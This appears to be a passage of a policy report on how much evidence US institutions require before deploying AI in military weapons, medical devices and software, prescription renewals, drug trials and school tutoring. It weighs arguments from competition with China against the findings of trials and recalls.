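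NSPM-11 also limits what AI companies can do after a sale, a response to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to drop two contract terms that barred the use of Claude in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. In his January memorandum, Hegseth had already ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in all of its AI contracts within 180 days.

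Anthropic's limits were a strict extra barrier to deployment, since no amount of testing by the Pentagon would have satisfied them. Removing them leaves the government's own tests as the main safeguard, because a requirement that uses be lawful doesn't set a standard of performance, though it is fair to object to a company deciding which weapons a democracy may have. Under NSPM-11, vendors also may not disable or substantially change a model in use without the government's knowledge and approval. This applies even if the company has safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw after delivery will have to persuade the Pentagon to act on it. The rule protects troops from losing a tool mid-battle, but it makes the Pentagon's own monitoring more important.

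### The missing revision

NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. No revised version had become public by early December. Congress may know more, since the secretary must notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change. Until a new version is published, the 2023 version is the best guide to what the Pentagon requires.

Changing a definition could reduce the evidence required before deployment as much as cutting a test. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of a drone swarm sent to attack a particular formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. If the swarm may search for them one by one, it does much of the target selection itself. The current directive says that a general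 class, such as all tanks of one model, is not a "specific target group", but it doesn't say when a scattered formation stops being one. A looser definition would let more weapons count as semi-autonomous, which would exempt them from senior review. Extending the directive to targeting software, as CSIS proposes, would instead bring more systems under it.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the hurry. In a letter quoted in DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, he warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might then withdraw access to their bases or airspace. He added that an enemy could cause such incidents on purpose by manipulating systems that the military had fielded too quickly. His argument makes rivalry a reason for more testing. Weapons need evidence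 that they work when an enemy is trying to fool them, which medical scanners don't need.

The Senate's version of the annual defense bill would put some of the directive's testing procedures for fully autonomous weapons into law. According to NOTUS, it would also make the Pentagon report incidents involving such weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. A Senate panel had approved the rules by July (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). If the rules were enacted, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them, because it can waive only requirements that are not in statute. Both Republicans and Democrats have pushed for guardrails, although Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, cautioned that any policy may be out of date in six months and has to take account of what adversaries are doing.

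The Pentagon is building an organization to buy autonomous weapons faster. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it is due to begin operating on October 1, 2027. The command is to have its own budget and buying powers. If Congress doesn't grant them, the secretary can delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

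*Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) reports that Hegseth also suggested the military would test weapons on battlefields whenever feasible. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors government spending, told Turse that the purpose of the command was to cut out oversight by deploying untested weapons. Murphy's claim goes further than Hegseth's words, since a weapon can pass ordinary tests before it is tried in combat. The directive defines fielding as putting a weapon into operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". If the Pentagon calls a first use in combat an experiment, it could therefore argue that the weapon has not been fielded and doesn't yet need the second senior review.

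### What wartime urgency justifies

Hegseth told officials to approach trade-offs between risks "as if we were at war". An actual war can justify accepting less evidence if more people would die waiting for a weapon than further testing would save. Suppose a hypothetical drone interceptor would save six soldiers a month if it works, but has a 30% chance of a defect that would kill 20 people before anyone withdrew it. A one-month test would find the defect. Waiting for the test would lose 0.7 × 6, or 4.2 lives on average, and prevent 0.3 × 20, or six deaths, so the army should test even in wartime. If commanders would notice the defect after five deaths, the test would prevent only 1.5 deaths on average, and skipping it would save lives.

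In peacetime, deploying the interceptor before the test is finished saves lives only if a war starts during the test. If the chance of that is one in a hundred, waiting would lose about 0.04 lives on average, and the test is worthwhile in both versions. A war between great powers would put far more lives at stake, but a defect in a weapon that the whole military relied on would also do far more harm. Acting "as if" at war therefore means accepting as much harm from mistakes as in wartime, even though deploying sooner would probably save no one.

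Threats short of war are an intermediate case. Drones already endanger troops and bases, and the Pentagon has been shortening its approval process for weapons that shoot them down. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the task force in charge won't accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". This argument concerns people who may be attacked soon, and it would hold even if nobody thought of AI as a national contest. Directive 3000.09 already allows for it by exempting supervised defensive systems from the senior review, though not from testing.

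The strongest argument for urgency comes from Ukraine. CSIS reports that drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, and that a single small attack drone may take three to six people to operate. Enemy jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone, so software that can complete the mission without a pilot would be valuable. Both sides test new versions in combat and use the results to improve them. CSIS concludes that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from every engagement and the United States can't match that by deliberating.

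CSIS is less consistent about how far ahead Russia is. It states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems, but also that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish and that Russia's V2U drone comes closest. Most of what outsiders know about the V2U comes from Ukrainian intelligence. A Russian lead in learning is plausible, but reports of what one drone can do are weak grounds for changing another country's rules.

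CSIS may be right about the lead, but the remedy it proposes is more testing. It recommends that the United States start experimenting now in its own exercises, "in environments the United States controls", and analyze each mission to find out where the systems fail. That would speed up learning without making a real battle the first serious test. It would also require many more people who can evaluate weapons, but the Pentagon's independent test office had half as many positions in January as eight months earlier.

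### Could lower military standards spread?

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies and some AI safety organizations have used a supposed arms race to replace established safety engineering with vaguer methods. As a result, they say, the military will accept more risk from AI. They trace today's risk thresholds for safety-critical systems to Cold War risk analyses, such as those for nuclear systems. If defense work set the standard then, it could now set a weaker one.

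The military's standards of evidence may spread to civilian uses of AI. The military and civilian agencies buy general-purpose models from the same few companies, and a developer that builds its release process around the Pentagon's 30-day target has little reason to keep a slower one for everyone else. Vendors can also present military use as proof of quality. A hospital administrator who hears that the armed forces rely on a model may assume that they tested it thoroughly, when they may instead have counted how many people used it.

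The effect of military procurement on civilian evidence requirements is so far mostly a forecast. Civilian regulators have their own laws and tests, and military use of a similar product does not get a medical device approved. Civilian rules can also influence military ones. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), NSPM-11 called for an AI governance policy for national security systems that is as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, the civilian rule. If the new policy follows M-25-21 closely, some military software will be subject to a pre-deployment evidence requirement for the first time.

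## Health care

The evidence that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires for an AI product depends on whether the product is legally a medical device, which generally means that its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. This definition covers software that looks for tumors in chest scans but not software that schedules appointments.

Nearly all AI devices reach the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The company usually submits test results, such as how often the software agreed with radiologists on stored scans, but it generally doesn't have to show that patients do better. For a low- or moderate-risk product with no suitable predecessor, the company uses the De Novo route and must show that the product is safe and effective in its own right. The riskiest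 devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) covers 691 AI devices, only three of which took that route.

Clearance by similarity makes sense for small changes, such as a slightly better thermometer, that don't need a clinical trial. But the comparisons form chains. A new scan reader can qualify by matching one from 2020 that itself matched one from 2016, even if nobody ever checked whether the 2016 product helped patients. According to Lin and colleagues, about a third of the AI devices cleared this way trace back to products that didn't use AI.

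### How few devices have trials behind them

Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list in August 2024. Companies reported a clinical study for 505 of them, said they had done none for 218, and left it unclear for the other 180. Only 12 devices (1.3%) had a randomized study.

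By December 5, 2025, the FDA had authorized 1,357 AI devices. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link 34 of them to a registered trial. The main outcome in three of those trials was something patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function. Most of the others measured accuracy or something similar. The 1,059 radiology devices had three registered trials among them.

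These counts probably understate what doctors know. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, which can miss a study that began after clearance. In one of the large trials, Sweden's MASAI, which enrolled more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 29% more cancers and had 44% less reading to do. MASAI was a good trial, but it tested only one product and provides little evidence about a thousand others.

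Accuracy on stored scans is decent evidence that software can detect what radiologists detect. The danger in the earlier example of scan software, however, was that radiologists who have the software might look less carefully, and only a study of doctors using the tool could show whether they do.

Recalls give a rough idea of what the missing studies might have caught. In Windecker and colleagues' data, companies had recalled 2.6% of the devices with a reported clinical study and 7.8% of those explicitly reported as having none. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) also found that devices with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Part of this pattern may have nothing to do with the AI, because 29 of the 43 recalled products combined software with physical equipment, which can fail in more ways. Lin and colleagues list recalls for a low battery and for lubricating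 grease that left marks on head scans, although three-quarters of the recalls they list involved software.

Few harms have been reported. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse events: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. That is mildly reassuring, but a missed tumor is seldom reported, because the doctor who trusted the software doesn't know it missed anything.

Medical AI already faced a low bar for evidence before Trump returned to office, whatever effect the race argument has had since. Lin and colleagues' list of devices ends in July 2023, and only six of those devices had data from a randomized trial.

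### The guidance of January 2026

Congress took some medical software away from the FDA in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The exemption covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps health professionals choose a diagnosis or treatment. Such software is not a device if it meets four criteria:

1. It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and monitors.
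2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, rather than to a patient.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The chest-scan software fails the first criterion, so the FDA still reviews it. A program that reads a patient's records and suggests a drug for high blood pressure can meet all four criteria, in which case its developer does not have to give the FDA any evidence.

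On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on these criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The 2022 version had treated software that gives one answer, instead of a list of options, as a device. The FDA still reads the statute that way, but it now plans to use enforcement discretion, meaning it won't apply that reading, when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets the other criteria. A later commissioner could reverse this policy without a new law.

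The law firm Covington points out that under the old rule, if a patient's condition called for one particular drug, a developer seemed to need to add worse choices to the list to stay exempt. Removing that incentive probably makes the software better.

The FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate" in the new exception, so a developer has to judge for itself whether only one option is right for the patient. A developer that is confident in its product can therefore avoid review without testing whether the software picks the right option.

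Covington concludes that the guidance "does not represent a fundamental deregulatory shift". Software that analyzes images is still subject to FDA review. Tools for urgent decisions are too, because the FDA only moved the restriction on them from the third criterion to the fourth. The guidance doesn't mention AI, although the FDA promoted it as an AI policy. The law firm Cooley also called the updates incremental in the title of *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

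Other lawyers see more of a change. Arnold & Porter's *FDA "Cuts Red Tape" on Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearable Products* (2026) describes "major interpretive changes" to the third criterion and predicts that companies will release more products without FDA review. The FDA's new examples include software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA also deleted its discussion of automation bias, people's tendency to accept what a machine suggests, which is still a good reason to worry about single answers.

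The FDA reversed itself most clearly in a companion guidance on wellness products, issued the same day. In July 2025 it had warned WHOOP, which sells wearable trackers, that its blood pressure feature was a medical device. Six months later, the guidance listed a very similar wrist-worn product as an example of a wellness device that needs no review. The maker must still validate the readings, but the FDA doesn't check that evidence before the product goes on sale.

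Covington is right about the rule as a whole. But for a developer whose program gives one answer, the change can determine whether the FDA reviews the program at all. The loss is smaller than for a drug, because a review by similarity would rarely have included a trial. It would, however, have included some performance data and brought the product under the FDA's system for reporting malfunctions.

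The FDA also issued both documents without asking for comments first. Its regulations require it to invite comments before issuing major guidance, unless it decides that this isn't feasible or appropriate. Arnold & Porter found no sign that it had made such a decision, so opponents might challenge the guidance in court. The FDA may instead have considered the revisions minor, which would support Covington's reading but is hard to reconcile with how Marty Makary, then the commissioner, announced them.

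### Reasons that don't need a rival

Makary said the guidance would cut unnecessary regulation and "promote innovation to keep America first". Only the aim of keeping America first depends on other countries, and he didn't say who would overtake it or how. Critics of the 2022 version, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had mostly complained that the FDA was imposing conditions that Congress never wrote, an objection that doesn't depend on foreign competition.

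The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, gave similar reasons in the AI strategy it published in December 2025. The strategy mainly concerns the department's own work. It encourages staff to try AI tools first, echoing the White House plan, and its introduction says bureaucracy and busywork have slowed the department down. Alongside this call for speed, it commits HHS to OMB's safeguards for high-impact uses, which require evidence.

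Later that month, the department's health technology office proposed ending a transparency requirement. Since 2025, it has required developers of certified health-record software to give hospitals up to 31 kinds of information about the predictive tools they supply, including what data they used to train the tools and how they tested them. The office presented the proposal as part of a deregulation drive to reduce costs, which is again a domestic reason.

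This duty matters because many such tools never go to the FDA. One was a program from the records company Epic that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a study in which it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Without disclosure, a hospital has to discover such problems itself, and smaller hospitals seldom have anyone who can. A disclosure form wouldn't have improved the program, however, and a busy hospital might not have read it.

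### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone further than the FDA by letting software make a decision that the law reserves for professionals. In January 2026 the state began a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions that a licensed provider has written. State and federal law technically don't allow this, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signaled that it didn't plan to intervene. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an analysis in JAMA Health Forum, explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy terms.

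The contract sets its own evidence requirement. The system covers about 190 common drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and excludes injections. Physicians check its output for the first 250 patients. In the next phase the company samples 10% of cases, and after that it checks cases at random.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They asked for more information about the rest, which then went to a second physician. At least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. When the AI declined to renew, physicians agreed 69% of the time and called it overly cautious in the rest.

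The 91% is more informative than the 97%. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the score. Some of the renewals that the first physician approved might also have failed a second review. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, but the state has started an independent review.

Even if physicians found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, with one renewal each, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Once the company samples only a tenth of cases for review, physicians would not see most of the dangerous renewals. A fair evaluation would compare the AI with human doctors, who also renew prescriptions in a hurry, but the published results don't include that comparison.

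In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the trial's immediate suspension, saying it had learned of the program only after the system was live. State officials replied that they vet each company's safety plan thoroughly, and they have since set up a joint working group with the board.

Utah and Doctronic seem to have justified AI prescription renewals without appealing to competition with China. Doctronic's founders say that patients who don't take their medicine account for 125,000 preventable deaths a year, and that some of them run out of refills. The Utah Department of Commerce promises faster renewals and better access to care in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). These are claims about the harm caused by delay, and Utah can check them by counting how many patients stop missing doses. An argument about racing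 China would be weak here anyway, since China's own trial rules ban automatically generated prescriptions.

### China and the first trials of new drugs

Competition with China is an explicit argument in a program for drugs. *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*, an August 2026 article by senior FDA official Karim Mikhail, discusses Phase 1 trials, the first tests of a drug in people. Mikhail warned that "America is losing ground on clinical trials" and promised to regain "our edge over foreign competitors". He wrote that trials that may take up to two years in the United States take nine months in China.

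HHS's plan, *Operation Trialblazer* (2026), provides more of the evidence needed to support a race argument. China's share of the world's Phase 1 trials passed America's in 2021. Global companies spent over $137 billion in 2025 on licenses for products from China, and Chinese companies could account for 35% of the drugs that the FDA approves by 2040 if current trends continue. HHS also quotes a national commission's warning that the United States could lose military and economic advantages in biotechnology to China within years.

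The same plan shows that the FDA's formal review causes little of the delay. A company may begin its trial 30 days after the FDA receives its application, a wait HHS calls comparable to those in China and Australia. Companies take longer to reach that point, averaging 380 days from requesting a preliminary meeting to filing the application. After the review, ethics reviews and contracts with hospitals can add up to 13 months. According to Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), Makary put the equivalent of the 380-day period in China at 220 days, although he counted to the go-ahead rather than the filing.

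HHS believes it can save companies 6 to 12 months, partly by telling them what they don't need to submit. Some companies file more than six months of data on a drug's stability, although the FDA asks only for enough to cover the trial. Dropping that extra work doesn't reduce the evidence the FDA requires.

Other changes do lower the amount of evidence required. Companies have traditionally tested many drugs in two animal species before giving them to people, and the FDA now says that one species, or a method without animals, may be enough in certain cases. Animal tests can mislead. In 2006, six volunteers in London became critically ill after receiving an antibody that monkeys had tolerated. That is a reason both to look for better tests and to be careful about the first human dose.

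The FDA formally launched a pilot program on September 15, 2026, according to Wu's *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research* (2026). The program changes who examines the evidence. Companies will work with universities, contract research firms and other outside institutions, which will help prepare the application and check its data. The FDA will review each part as it arrives and still make the final decision. This could save months without removing any tests. But Mikhail also wants some of these institutions to run the trials, so an institution could check whether a trial is ready to begin while expecting to earn money from it.

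Some of the reasons for the program would hold without China. Patients gain if useful drugs reach them sooner, and unclear instructions waste money in any country. Other reasons depend on international rivalry, including the loss of investment, jobs and research to other countries and HHS's concern that the FDA has less oversight when trials move abroad. Even if 35% of newly approved drugs come from Chinese companies, American patients will take them too. The United States would lose profits and perhaps secure supplies, but not the treatments, unless China withheld them.

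HHS also concedes that China's most flexible route, which lets researchers begin some advanced trials on their own initiative, involves "some tradeoffs around oversight and quality control". It doesn't propose to copy that route and mostly wants to catch up by cutting paperwork and waiting time. That is the best kind of response to a rival because patients lose nothing by it.

### From drug trials to medical AI

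Business groups have begun to apply the competitiveness argument to AI. In August 2026 the FDA asked for views on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said in the announcement (FDA, 2026) that the United States "must lead" in shaping how AI is developed and used "safely and responsibly". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly calibrated regulatory system could mean "ceding U.S. leadership in medical AI" to countries with more suitable rules.

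The Chamber doesn't name those countries or estimate what America would lose, and few of its detailed requests depend on the competitiveness argument. It wants clear criteria for how risky a product is, with worked examples, and requirements that rise gradually with risk. It also asks the FDA to test specific tasks instead of a general "competency", and to say when shadow testing is good enough, which suggests that the aim isn't to avoid testing. In a shadow test, the software runs alongside doctors without affecting care, so it produces evidence from real patients at very little risk.

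One of the Chamber's requests would lower the standard of evidence for some products. The Chamber asks the FDA not to presume that a tool is riskier because patients use it directly. It argues that the risk depends on what happens between the software's answer and the treatment. That is true when a doctor sees the answer first, but a patient using the tool at home may have nobody to catch a mistake.

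The FDA has not decided any of this. Its paper lists 26 questions and is not even draft guidance, as Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target*. As of September, according to MedTech Dive, no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. People are therefore making the race argument before there is a requirement to lower, and it may affect how much evidence the FDA requires initially.

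### The Council on Competitiveness

American officials have tied medical testing to competitiveness before. In November 1991 the President's Council on Competitiveness, a White House body under Vice President Dan Quayle, announced a plan with the FDA to approve drugs faster. The plan called for hiring outside reviewers, relying more on approvals in other countries, and approving drugs for life-threatening diseases on earlier signs that they worked.

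Despite the council's name, the most urgent reason for faster drug approval was AIDS. Patients were dying while they waited for drugs, and activists had been protesting against the FDA's pace for years. Their argument did not depend on competition with other countries, and it was strong for the same reason that a lenient approval threshold suits drugs for pancreatic cancer.

The FDA adopted the last of the three proposals in December 1992 as "accelerated approval". It lets a company win approval by showing that a drug improves something likely to predict a benefit, such as the number of immune cells in an HIV patient's blood, and requires the company to confirm the benefit afterward. This moved part of the proof from before a drug is in use to after. Several HIV drugs reached patients early this way and turned out to work very well in combination.

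Accelerated approval lets a drug be sold before a trial confirms its benefit, but that confirmation can come late. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A larger trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on sale until 2023. The health department's inspector general reported in 2022 that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that about a third of those 104 had a trial behind schedule. Once a drug is on sale, its maker has little reason to hurry a study that could end its sales. Congress responded in late 2022 by letting the FDA require that the trial be under way before approval. Developers of medical AI who offer monitoring after deployment instead of testing before it would have the same incentive to delay.

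### When devices reached Europe first

Twenty years after the council's plan, the rival was Europe. A 2010 survey of more than 200 device companies, led by the Stanford professor and entrepreneur Josh Makower with support from industry groups, found that low- and moderate-risk devices took 31 months to reach the American market from a company's first contact with the FDA, compared with seven months in Europe. High-risk devices took 54 months in the United States and 11 in Europe. Companies with a grievance may have been more likely to respond, but nobody seriously disputed that Europe was faster. Industry leaders warned Congress that jobs and investment would follow the devices abroad, and that American patients were missing out.

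The FDA answered in May 2012 with a list of 12 devices that European bodies had approved and that later proved unsafe or ineffective. One was the CoStar stent, which did worse than an existing stent in an American trial. Another was PleuraSeal, a sealant for lung surgery whose maker withdrew it after complications in a trial. These two cases best support testing before approval, because an American requirement for evidence exposed the problems.

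Other examples on the list support the argument less well. The French company PIP had filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and a trial of properly made implants wouldn't have caught the fraud. The list also included a metal hip from DePuy that the FDA had never approved for resurfacing worn joints. But the FDA had cleared a closely related DePuy hip for full replacements without a clinical trial, based on its similarity to older devices. American patients received that hip, and DePuy recalled both in 2010.

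A list of failures can't show how often devices fail, and the industry had already tried to compare failure rates. A 2011 study by Boston Consulting Group for AdvaMed, the main American trade group for device makers, found that serious recalls were about as common in Europe as in the United States. If so, American patients were waiting longer without being any safer. That was a fair challenge, but recalls count only the problems that someone notices and reports, and Europe had no public central register of recalls at the time. Recall counts also miss devices that are harmless but don't work, and the extra American trials mostly tested whether devices worked. Grennan and Town's later work on stents, which compared benefits as well as risks, supported the American requirements.

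The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, disagreed with the industry in 2011. It concluded that clearance by similarity couldn't assure that devices were safe and effective, and recommended replacing it, but the FDA kept it. In 2012 Congress roughly doubled the fees that companies pay for device reviews, to $595 million over five years, in return for faster decisions. High-risk devices still needed evidence that they worked. Europe adopted stricter rules for devices in 2017, partly because of the implant and hip scandals, and companies soon warned that Europe was now falling behind.

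## Schools

A company can sell an AI tutor to American schools without anything like FDA clearance. No regulator checks whether classroom software helps children learn before they use it, and federal law bars the Department of Education from choosing schools' teaching materials. Privacy laws restrict what the company may do with pupils' data. The buyer, usually one of about 13,000 school districts, decides what evidence to require, subject to any conditions on the money it spends.

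Most districts are poorly equipped to ask for much evidence that AI tools work. According to *AI is in nearly every classroom*, an article on the website of Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, districts buy these tools with "almost no infrastructure to evaluate whether any of it is working". Even New York City Public Schools, the country's largest school system, currently reviews software only for privacy and security, though it has promised to add instructional effectiveness later, according to its policy page *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*.

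### The four evidence tiers

The closest thing to a national standard is in the funding rules. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, the main federal law on schools, recognizes four tiers of evidence for a product or teaching method:

1. **Strong:** at least one well-designed experiment, normally a randomized trial, found a statistically significant gain for pupils.
2. **Moderate:** at least one well-designed study found such a gain by comparing users with similar pupils, without assigning them at random.
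3. **Promising:** at least one well-designed study found that users did better, after adjusting for other differences between them and non-users.
4. **Demonstrates a rationale:** good research or a positive evaluation suggests that the product is likely to help, and someone is making an effort to study its effects.

A new AI tutor can reach the lowest tier before any pupil has learned from it. The company can cite the extensive research showing that human tutoring works, draw a diagram connecting its chatbot to the same benefits, and start a study. The law sets no deadline for finishing the study, so proof that the product works may come years after schools start using it, or never.

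The top tier is also easier to reach than it sounds, because one good result is enough. A company that ran ten trials of a useless tool would have about a 22% chance of getting a significant gain in at least one of them by luck. Under the department's guidance, a significant harmful result in another study can cancel out the good one, but nine trials that found no significant effect do not.

Congress requires one of the top three tiers of evidence for some federal funding for struggling schools. For much of the other federal money, the fourth tier is enough, or the requirement applies only where a state decides that evidence is reasonably available. Federal money is only about a tenth of school budgets, and a district that buys a chatbot with local taxes can ignore the tiers. As in medicine, little evidence was required well before anyone in Washington talked about an AI race in the classroom.

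### The federal push

On April 23, 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Advancing Artificial Intelligence Education for American Youth* (Federal Register, 2025). Its stated purpose was to ensure that the United States "remains a global leader in this technological revolution". The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances AI Education for American Youth* (2025), went further and referred to maintaining "America's global dominance".

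Trump set deadlines for promoting AI in schools without requiring anyone to show that pupils learn more. He gave the education secretary 90 days to explain how schools could spend federal grants on AI, including AI-based teaching materials and tutoring, and 120 days to start favoring AI in grants for teacher training. He also wanted online lessons about AI ready for classrooms within 180 days of the first partnerships with industry.

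In guidance issued in July 2025, the department told districts they could spend existing federal grants on AI materials, tutoring and career advice if they followed the grants' existing rules. It also asked them to keep teachers in charge and protect pupils' data. The day before, it had proposed making AI a priority in its competitive grants, which can give an applicant an advantage. Neither document required proof that the products improved learning, though the evidence tiers still applied wherever they had before, and officials could add evidence requirements to a particular competition. The administration therefore left the evidence requirements unchanged while encouraging schools to buy more products that had barely met them.

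Trump told the Education Department to use its "existing research programs" to help states and districts raise achievement with AI, and told the National Science Foundation to prioritize research on AI in education. But the department's research arm, the Institute of Education Sciences, had few resources left. In February 2025, officials had canceled about $900 million of its contracts, and layoffs in March cut its staff from more than 175 people to fewer than 20.

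The administration defended those cuts as a way to save money and shrink the department, not to beat China. The cuts still made evidence about AI harder to get, much as the cuts to the Pentagon's test office did. Concern about falling behind in AI would have been a good reason to protect that research.

### Teaching about AI and teaching with AI

Trump's order was meant to enable teachers to teach pupils about AI and to use AI in their teaching. The competitiveness argument supports the first aim much more directly than the second.

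Teaching about AI means explaining how models work, where they go wrong and how to build things with them. If Ding is right that countries gain power by having many people who can adapt a technology to ordinary work, these lessons could matter a good deal. More than 250 chief executives, including those of Microsoft and IBM, made a similar case in an open letter calling for computer science and AI education in every American high school, as Gioino (2026) recounts in *Mamdani to New York City kids*. A weak lesson on machine learning wastes only an hour, so schools can reasonably try such lessons before a trial has tested whether they work.

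Using an AI chatbot to help pupils with algebra or essays makes a country more competitive only if the pupils get better at them. A school would find that out by running a trial. Anyone who cites national competition as a reason to skip the trial is assuming that pupils will improve.

Speed also matters less in schools. A child who is eight in 2026 will finish high school around 2036 and will then use tools quite unlike today's. If an AI math tutor works, delaying it by a year still deprives this year's pupils of some benefit, whether or not there is a foreign rival.

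### What the trials have found

For *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (AI Hub for Education, November 2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues searched a Stanford collection of 1,686 papers on AI in schools. Only 52, about 3%, tested cause and effect well enough to meet the reviewers' standard, up from 20 in March. Many of the 52 studied college students, and only five of the newly added papers tested AI for pupils in American schools. The reviewers may have missed some good studies because the collection consists mainly of preprints and a language model did part of the screening.

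Studies have found that AI is more likely to help pupils when they use it to understand material than when it does the work for them, but neither use helps consistently. Some studies found gains up to a week later, but none has yet shown that AI produces lasting gains.

One of the more favorable trials took place in Sierra Leone, with 1,423 pupils in grades 7 and 8. For eight weeks, math teachers used a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini in half their lessons. Pupils worked in pairs toward goals the teacher set, and the class discussed the work. They scored 0.258 standard deviations higher than pupils in ordinary lessons, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

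That is a sizable gain for eight weeks. But Google built the tool and ran the trial with a partner, Fab AI. The design also can't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of working in pairs on well-structured tasks. Pupils who were already good at math gained more, so the tool might widen gaps within a class.

A larger American trial by Oreopoulos and colleagues was less encouraging. It included 6,997 pupils in grades 6 to 8 at 20 schools, who all practiced math on the same computer platform. Some had an AI tutor that gave hints and explanations. Separately, some had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, while others could progress more freely. Pupils with the tutor worked more slowly, finished fewer questions, and did no better overall on a later test. The tutor helped only those who had to get three in a row, and only on one of the items they had practiced.

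This kind of product could meet the fourth tier based on research into human tutoring, but the trial suggests that such research poorly predicts what a chatbot will do.

AI can also harm learning. In a Turkish trial with about 1,000 high school pupils, those who practiced math with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot got better marks during practice but scored 17% lower on an unaided exam than pupils who had practiced without AI. A second version, which withheld answers and gave teacher-written hints, largely avoided this harm. A school that looked only at practice marks would have concluded that the ordinary chatbot worked.

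Schools also can't rely on pupils' preferences to judge whether a tool helps them learn. In England, 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two passages by taking notes, asking a chatbot, or doing both. They preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, but those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least. Counting how many pupils use a tool is therefore a poor way to judge its value, as it is at the Pentagon. Many pupils may not use a tool at all. *Schools Ban AI For Students While Teachers Get It Free* describes two trials in which 40% to 47% of pupils never opened the tool.

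The results range from a clear gain to a clear loss, so a buyer can learn a lot from a test, as with stents. The trials lasted only eight weeks or a semester, which was long enough to tell a useful tool from a harmful one, but not to show whether the gains last.

Many of these trials used models that are now well out of date, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Newer models make fewer mistakes and may be better tutors, so an old trial that found no benefit is weak evidence about them. The Turkish result is harder to dismiss because pupils let the chatbot do their thinking, and a better model makes that easier.

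The economist David Deming has become more hopeful. In January 2026 he could find only a few good studies, which showed that AI without guardrails was bad for learning. By November he had read more than 75, mostly randomized trials, and found "some cause for optimism" (Deming, 2026, *The education of an AI skeptic*). He and the Stanford team differ in emphasis, but both think that how pupils use AI matters a great deal, which is a reason to test each product and each way of using it.

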